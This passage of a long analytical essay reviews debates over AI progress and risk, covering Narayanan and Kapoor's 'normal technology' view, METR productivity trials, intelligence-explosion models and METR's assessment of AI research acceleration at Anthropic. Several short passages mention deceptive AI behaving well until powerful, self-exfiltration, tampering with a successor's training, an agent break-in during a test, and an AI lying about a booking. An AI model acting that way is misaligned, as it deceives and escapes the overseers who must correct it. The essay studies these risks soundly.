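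LeCun's calculation is correct if a mistake can never be undone. But reasoning models often detect a wrong step and go back, and models that run their own programs can detect when something fails. If errors accumulated as he described, time horizons should not have grown from minutes to hours in two and a half years. The rest of his case is harder to judge. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that a system built around a language model can learn how a simple, unfamiliar video game works, but a real kitchen is very different. He may be right that physical skill needs a different design. That would matter less to the argument about catastrophe than it seems, because Carlsmith's first premise requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, whatever its design.

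Toby Ord has made the strongest case about cost. In essays published in 2025, he argued that the scaling laws the industry celebrates describe terrible returns. Reasoning models improved faster partly because they write far more before answering, which makes every answer more expensive. He also estimated from OpenAI's published charts that training models to reason uses computing power very inefficiently. Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking time takes roughly a ten-thousandfold increase in that training.

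Prices in 2026 only partly support Ord's argument. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra at its highest setting scored 6 points more than OpenAI's previous model, released two months earlier, and cost about 60% more per task. The best available performance was getting more expensive, as Ord would expect. But Astra also matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, released the same week, at $3.26 a task instead of $7.63. The price of a given level of performance can therefore fall sharply even while the price of the best performance rises.

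Ord's argument is about what happens when developers can no longer afford to increase computing power as quickly. Under the 2020 formula, a developer who doubles computing power each year instead of quadrupling it reduces the error about half as fast. Companies can't keep quadrupling it for long before they run short of chips, electricity or investors. Better methods might make up the difference, as reasoning did when pre-training slowed, but nobody can schedule such a discovery. It is reasonable to forecast that AI progress will slow in the late 2020s because it has become too expensive, and the failure of the 2025 claim is not much evidence against that forecast.

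## The view of AI as a normal technology

AI systems can improve quickly on tests without having much effect outside the laboratory. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, based a sceptical position on this gap in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that people can keep control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs, and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They present this as the median outcome and assign no probabilities to it. A normal technology can still be important in their sense, since they also call electricity and the internet normal.

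Some readers seem to have taken the essay as another claim that AI progress had stalled. Interest in it surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, and Narayanan and Kapoor called that surge strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Their argument is meant to hold however fast AI methods improve, so the rapid gains of 2026 don't count against it directly.

### From invention to everyday use

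The essay distinguishes invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people tend to conflate. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, which may require new laws, habits and ways of running a company. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention while the other three remain about as slow as before.

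Narayanan and Kapoor take their main example, electricity, from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were everywhere but did little for productivity. To gain much from them, factory owners had to rearrange whole factories around production lines, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. They could learn how to make these changes only by trying them.

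AI developers run into similar limits when they build products. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to surpass every human player. Self-driving cars also improve using data from their own driving, but this took more than two decades because developers cannot let cars crash repeatedly to learn from the results. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

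Diffusion is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about fifty uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A tool from the medical software company Epic seemed good at predicting sepsis when the company tested it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

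Software can spread faster than dynamos did, since anyone with a phone can try a new model on the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this objection by distinguishing access from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But most generative AI users used it rarely, and it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5% of working hours. This is a good reason to distrust headline adoption figures, though the data predate the agents that now work for hours without supervision.

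### How slow diffusion would reduce the risk

Slow diffusion gives regulators and engineers time to learn from an AI system's small failures before anyone depends on it for something larger. Suppose, for illustration, that a system for running hospitals has a dangerous fault that takes a year to find and fix. If use grows from 1% of hospitals to 2% in that year, the fault harms patients in one hospital in fifty, but if use grows to 50%, it harms patients in half of them.

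This bears mainly on Carlsmith's fifth premise, the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone, which he gave a 40% probability. A reader persuaded by the essay to lower that to 10%, while keeping his other figures, would put the total risk at about 1.3% instead of 5.1%.

The reasoning assumes that faults appear early. A badly made sepsis tool performs badly from its first day in a hospital. But a system that understood its situation might behave well while it had little power and badly once it had a lot. In that case, years of slow, successful use would make people trust it more. Slow diffusion would still give researchers more time to look for such a system, but no small disasters would warn them.

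### Control without equal intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the common argument that humans could no more control a superintelligence than chimpanzees can control humans. They think power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. People today have brains much like those of their distant ancestors but vastly more power, thanks to their tools and accumulated knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another of these tools, so they think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own.

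Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. In the scenario people fear, capable systems gain power, and powerful systems then escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer to prevent the first step by keeping systems from gaining that much power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that this step can't be prevented, so they concentrate on alignment, which would make powerful systems safe.

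"AI as Normal Technology" proposes controlling AI mostly with methods from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of "least privilege", a program gets access only to what its task requires. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a safety threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. Auditors test systems before release, monitors track them in use, and simpler, more reliable programs can check the actions of more capable ones. None of these methods requires the controller to be more intelligent than the system. The essay predicts that a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. It doesn't rely on a person approving every decision, because that person would soon approve decisions without scrutiny or lose business to a less careful competitor.

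Competition might lead companies to skip these precautions. The essay argues that neglecting safety to compete is an old problem with familiar remedies, and that the careful firm did best in self-driving cars. Waymo took a conservative approach and leads the field on safety, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But car crashes are public and regulators can quickly revoke a licence, while a laboratory's internal failures are much easier to hide. The essay also omits military AI, where the pressure to hand control to AI may be greatest.

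Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI did much better at either, that would undermine their claim that humans with tools are already near the limit of what is possible. Their standard for persuasion is quite high, so talking someone into giving £20 to charity would count for little, because people often give to charity anyway.

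### METR's trial of experienced programmers

If test scores overstate how useful AI is, as the essay argues, the gap should appear when people use AI for real work. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial by METR, the organisation that measures AI time horizons.

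METR recruited 16 programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. They listed 246 repairs and improvements that they wanted to make anyway, which took about two hours each on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. In 136 tasks they could use any AI tool they liked, or none, and in the other 110 they could not use generative AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour and recorded many of their screens.

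The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts' predictions were even less accurate, with 34 economists forecasting a saving of 39% and 54 machine-learning specialists forecasting 38%.

In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer. Judging by the programmers' own forecasts, random assignment had by chance put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and Becker and colleagues corrected for this. The corrected figure of 19% is still uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39%.

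Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI tools were unreliable, and the tools lacked background knowledge that nobody had written down. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Inexperience with Cursor was a less convincing explanation, because programmers who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others.

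The trial supports the essay in two ways. First, the same models did very well on programming tests at the time, so test scores were a poor guide to their value in these projects. Second, two of the five causes, large established systems and unwritten knowledge, are the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow diffusion. But the trial covered only 16 people, in the kind of work where AI was least useful, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from it. A beginner, or someone starting a new program, might well have saved time.

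The programmers' misjudgment of how AI affected their speed may be the more lasting result. They could predict fairly well which tasks would take longest, but after weeks of using AI they were still wrong about whether it helped. Other workers' estimates of how much AI speeds them up, including those of workers at AI companies, could be wrong by as much.

### The follow-up, and why it was hard to run

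METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools. This time 57 programmers took part, ten of them from the first trial, and they worked on more than 800 tasks. These are the results beside the original one (a minus sign means that AI saved time):

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
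| Follow-up, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In less than a year, AI had apparently gone from slowing the returning programmers down to speeding them up by about the same amount. But both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

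In a hypothetical example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each. This reduces the total from 20 hours to 15.5, a saving of 22.5%. If the programmer submits only the seven unaffected tasks to an experiment, the measured saving is zero.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably drove away more people. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

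*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis from 2026, tried to account for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. It puts METR's overall result at a 6% speed-up, or about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high figures. A 20% speed-up would be large for a new tool but still well within what a normal technology can do.

The follow-up therefore weakens the sceptics' argument from the first trial, but it does not refute the essay. The 19% slowdown is no longer a reliable description of current AI. Programmers' reluctance to give up the tools is itself evidence that the tools are valuable, although the first trial showed that people can enjoy a tool that slows them down.

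### Output and adoption in 2026

Some researchers measure what people produce instead of how long they take. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Coding activity can overstate the gain, because AI may write longer code. In METR's first trial, when programmers used AI, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take, and the work took longer. Releases are a more reliable measure. Faster coding leads to a much smaller gain in the software people release and use, because somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

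Figures for whole companies follow a similar pattern. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were extending their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The share of firms telling the US Census Bureau that they use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. At that rate it would take nearly ten years to reach 80%. Adoption may happen sooner, because new technologies often spread faster after a slow start. However, a firm can answer yes to the Census Bureau's question even if it uses AI only a little.

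All this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy well, but it fits their opponents' account almost as well, because their opponents also expect a fairly ordinary economy until shortly before AI can do nearly everything people can.

### A catastrophe that doesn't wait for customers

A company that develops AI can use it without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. If its models can do AI research, it can run thousands of them in its own data centres on the day they are ready. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, makes a similar argument in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the essay. The group expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable as a result that today's arguments about what AI can't do will no longer apply.

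The essay's weakest point is that it treats the speed of AI development as largely irrelevant, on the grounds that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. A misaligned system inside a laboratory could copy itself to outside computers, or tamper with the training of its successor, before the company had sold it to anyone. The essay mentions an agent that escapes and copies itself, and classes this as a misalignment problem, but slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not prevent such an escape. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 happened during a test and involved no customer.

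Narayanan and Kapoor argue that recursive self-improvement would run into limits outside the laboratory. They think AI as capable as the best people in every respect can't be built just by scaling up models in the laboratory, because it would have to learn from the real world, and that learning would be slow even with better design. They expect automation in AI research to increase gradually, as it has for years, with no single moment at which self-improvement takes off. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

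The strength of this answer depends on whether AI research is more like chess or driving, the paper's two examples. Much of the research happens inside a computer, as chess does, where a program can often score the result and a failed experiment injures nobody. But some of it is slow, as with driving, because large training runs take months and are expensive, and nobody can fully test a model's usefulness without users. The limits imposed by the outside world are a serious obstacle to a system that needs to master medicine or run factories, but a much smaller one to a system that needs only to be very good at programming, hacking and deceiving its overseers. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a system to be good at everything.

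Critics also doubt that people could control such a system with existing methods. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that technical progress on alignment is urgently needed, and suggests that the essay it criticises is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but people's motives for believing a claim are weak evidence about whether it is true, and this applies equally to arguments about the motives of people who fear AI.

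### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 Kapoor and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for predictions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then brought the two groups together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November.

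Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. Both also accept that strong AGI developed and deployed within the next decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would take that to mean their view had failed. They claim that strong AGI won't arrive by 2030, but they don't claim that society could comfortably absorb it if it did. Their position is therefore reassuring only if their forecast about capabilities is right, a dependence that the essay's emphasis on diffusion understates.

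They agreed that AI might match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, so high scores in 2026 are consistent with both views. They also agreed that in 2029 an AI system might still fail to book a flight to Paris and then lie about having booked it, and that in early 2029 AI systems would probably not be able to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, however, systems had begun to do so by the summer of 2026, though not reliably.

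The two groups agree on a surprising amount of policy. Both say that alignment remains unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that no current system should have autonomous control of anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. Both want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and governments that understand the technology. They also agree that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. Agreeing to this partly concedes the objection about laboratories, since secrecy would matter much less if risk began only when customers started using a product.

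### Resilience or restriction

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted the essay's economics but not its view of safety. He recounted Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that new technologies, such as meatpacking and coal mining, normally go through a chaotic, unsafe period before regulation catches up. That history is reassuring only if society survives the chaotic period. Thompson argued that AI can pose risks that even its developers don't foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary measures such as forbidding companies to release some models.

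Narayanan and Kapoor replied on 21 May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They noted that Thompson had found the economic news so far consistent with a normal technology, since growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. They conceded that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't need an organisation to adopt AI before using it. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

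"AI as Normal Technology" favours helping defenders over restricting access to AI. It recommends building resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the source. When computer worms spread across the early internet, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies improved their software, paid people who reported flaws and installed fixes faster. Programs that find security flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. To guard against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attackers used AI.

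"AI as Normal Technology" argues that restricting access to AI would have greater drawbacks and achieve less than strengthening defences against its misuse. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so a ban would delay access by only a few months unless governments also controlled what researchers could publish and companies could share. The paper does not strongly object to milder steps, such as voluntary tests before release that give defenders time to prepare.

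This is a strong case against relying on bans to stop criminals. It is less persuasive about existential catastrophe, because nobody recovers from one, so resilience can help only by keeping a smaller disaster from becoming one. Limiting what a laboratory may do with its own most capable models also differs from keeping a technology out of everyone's hands, since a regulator would need to inspect only a few large companies.

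The next day Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from one prompt for $916.92. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had not released the prompt, the code or the records of the run. Students often write simple operating systems, so the agents might have copied one. But Kapoor and colleagues accepted the growing evidence that agents could do some kinds of work for very long periods without getting stuck. Accepting this progress while doubting a company's account of it is consistent with their essay.

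Narayanan and Kapoor's own theory predicts a difficulty for their preferred policy of resilience, because defences also take time to spread. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly protected, and these are among the institutions that change most slowly. An attacker can use a new model in the week it comes out, while a hospital may need years to replace its software. They acknowledge that the transition won't be smooth by default, and that the American government is poor at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. They would still rather improve ordinary policymaking than bypass it with emergency powers.

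## The measured speed-up of AI research at Anthropic

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement could defeat their thesis. The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Such a machine would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

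The philosopher David Chalmers turned this into a step-by-step argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that people will build AI as intelligent as humans, that this will lead to somewhat more intelligent AI, and that this in turn will lead to AI as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. The last step also depends on his "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of machines can design one that is 10% more capable, 25 generations multiply capability by nearly eleven. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

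David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against the proportionality thesis in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years or so now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI reduces that to zero, the research goes only twice as fast. Thorstad also argues that growth in inputs need not produce equal growth in intelligence. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to keep improving at a steady rate.

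These are good reasons to doubt that an intelligence explosion is inevitable, but they don't show that it can't happen. Chips kept improving because the industry kept hiring more researchers. In Good's scenario the new researchers are machines, and their number and quality grow with every improvement in AI. Whether an explosion happens therefore depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next idea.

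### When progress feeds on itself

A simple model makes this exact. Suppose that the level of AI software, S, grows as a power of all the research effort that has ever gone into it, R:

S = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that effort per month is proportional to S. Each new doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but the researchers work twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the one before, is therefore

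2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is above 1, the doublings get shorter. If it is below 1, they get longer, and progress slows even though machines are doing all the work. Here is what happens if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 39 months | 53.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
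| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3 months | 3.3 years |

Taken literally, an r of 1.2 implies infinitely many doublings within about nine years. That can't happen because software efficiency must have some limit, so r has to fall eventually. An explosion in this model is therefore a period of accelerating progress that eventually ends, and a sceptic can reasonably ask how much progress it would produce before then.

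Nobody knows r well enough to say which row of the table applies. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group, used a central value of 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4 each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and at 3.6 it takes 39% less time. Epoch AI's researchers estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, but chess programs may be a poor guide to language models. Better data are hard to get because the laboratories' staff, computing power and results have all grown together, so it is difficult to tell how much of the results came from staff and how much from computing power.

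The model also leaves out experiments. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and better software doesn't supply more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If computing power stays fixed, doubling the labour then speeds up research by only 46%. With r at 1.2, each doubling of software would take about 22% longer than the last instead of 11% less, and r would have to exceed 1.8 before progress accelerated. This is Thorstad's bottleneck with a number attached. (Some published estimates of r already allow for it, so it would be wrong to apply the discount twice.)

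### What the laboratories count

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much of their research they have automated. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

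Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated what the eightfold increase in code implies for research output. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa (2026) calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The assumption about quality looks especially doubtful, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial wrote more code with AI but took longer to do their work.

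Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic's own models made the estimates, and leading a piece of work is weak evidence of how much the work mattered. OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities, and they had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

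Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February case about the risks of automated research and concluded that the survey behind it provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own trial had also shown that people can badly misjudge their own speed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published the first outside measurement on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, headcount and spending on AI agents, and held about fifteen interviews. They did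 not try out the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in its analysis. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

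METR's broader judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It reached this estimate by weighing the index against the interviews and a lot of unpublished evidence, not by using a formula. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the estimate, but not all. The staff had reason to be cautious because they thought a large acceleration would be surprising, since with diminishing returns and no faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models), something else would have had to grow remarkably quickly.

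METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 is more subjective still. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thought factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, mentions hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as things that might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted. If the overall pace has doubled, the simplest reading of the 80% figure is that, without AI's help, Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

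Those staff also reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from informal Slack polls in which people voted by adding an emoji to a message. METR gave the polls very little weight, which seems right because an engineer who finishes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the results.

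### The part played by unreleased models

METR's result depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put the acceleration at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models.

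The extra models also help to distinguish a lasting speed-up from a single jump. A company that discovers a better method may make one large gain and then return to its old pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company normally gains 10 points a year and a new method adds 9 points at once. It gains 19 points that year, so its progress looks 1.9 times as fast, but the next year it gains 10 again. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, because they kept improving at the faster pace after the jump. But there are only three of them, covering a few months, and outsiders have to take their scores on trust.

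When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration came out at 1.4. It offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do. A low starting point can make a big difference. If a company now gains 15.2 points a year, that is 1.9 times an earlier rate of 8 but only 1.4 times an earlier rate of 11. (These numbers are invented too.)

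Epoch AI's public index partly supports the sceptics here. The best models from all companies have kept close to one steady trend since September 2024, with no obvious change in October 2025. Anthropic may have been catching up after a slow period. The companies' unreleased models may also now be so far ahead of their public ones that the public record no longer shows the pace of research, as the forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

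The AECI also consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check. Models can learn such tasks by trial and error, so they may improve faster on them than on the judgement that research requires. METR lists this among the reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration. It says it might also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has at times understated how much more useful the models had become.

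### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR admits that this forces the public to rely on its judgement far more than it should have to.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted this criticism. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would be commercially harmful and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the danger. This reason is plausible, but a company with something to hide would also give it. METR at least wrote its own conclusions, and it says where they depend on evidence it can't show.

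It's not obvious whether Anthropic would have wanted to find a large speed-up or a small one. Under its safety policy of July 2026, progress counts as dramatically accelerated once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic plans to have stronger protections against theft and closer monitoring of its research in place by then. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was a factor of just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed the threshold.

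A company about to sell shares might want to tell investors that its research is accelerating, but it would also want to avoid crossing a threshold that obliges it to take expensive measures. These incentives conflict, so we can't infer much from the company's motives about whether the figure is right.

### How hard would AI have to be working?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the redacted evidence. She argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) that if AI has really doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by far more.

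Cotra reasons backwards through the stages of research. Capabilities depend on both training compute and better software, and she assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If each used to contribute half of the progress, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast, since half plus three halves is two. If software used to contribute two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.

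Better software in turn takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments hasn't grown any faster, labour has to speed up by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today's labour speed-up is ten times, which she describes as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

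She points out that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. But that agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR itself considers the polls very poor evidence. A sceptic can also argue in reverse that if it is hard to believe AI makes researchers ten times as fast, it is also hard to believe AI has doubled the pace of progress. In the earlier *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

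Tadepalli argues that METR's measurement can be right without implying a tenfold gain. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that trains finished models, but not in the computing power used for research. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has good reason to buy more of the latter. Under Greenblatt's formula, tripling the pace of software progress takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute grows no faster than before, but only three times the labour if research compute also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half, rather than 80%.

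Part of this disagreement is about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. But the distinction between AI labour and compute still matters for forecasting, because AI labour can grow as fast as the models improve, whereas chips cost money and come from factories that take years to build. The more the acceleration depends on research compute, the sooner a chip shortage would slow it down. That dependence would also give governments something to regulate, as Tadepalli notes.

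### Engineering without judgement

Other evidence suggests that AI is still some way from doing the research by itself. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and co-authors gave research questions from two papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors read the results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave much the same result.

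Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have judged work on their own subject harshly. Still, the result fits what Anthropic's staff told METR. They said that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people and has so far made few fully autonomous contributions. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. That is a large gain in engineering, but people still decide which ideas are worth trying. The staff also described early signs of more independent work by AI, so this division of labour may not last.

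In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam looked at OpenAI's figures and read its models' results on real research tasks as flat, even while their scores on other tests kept rising. He would expect the research results to rise too if models were getting much better at research. His reading is a useful check on the claim that better test scores mean better researchers. However, a test of what a model can do alone doesn't measure how much it helps a person, and OpenAI's results can't show what happened inside Anthropic.

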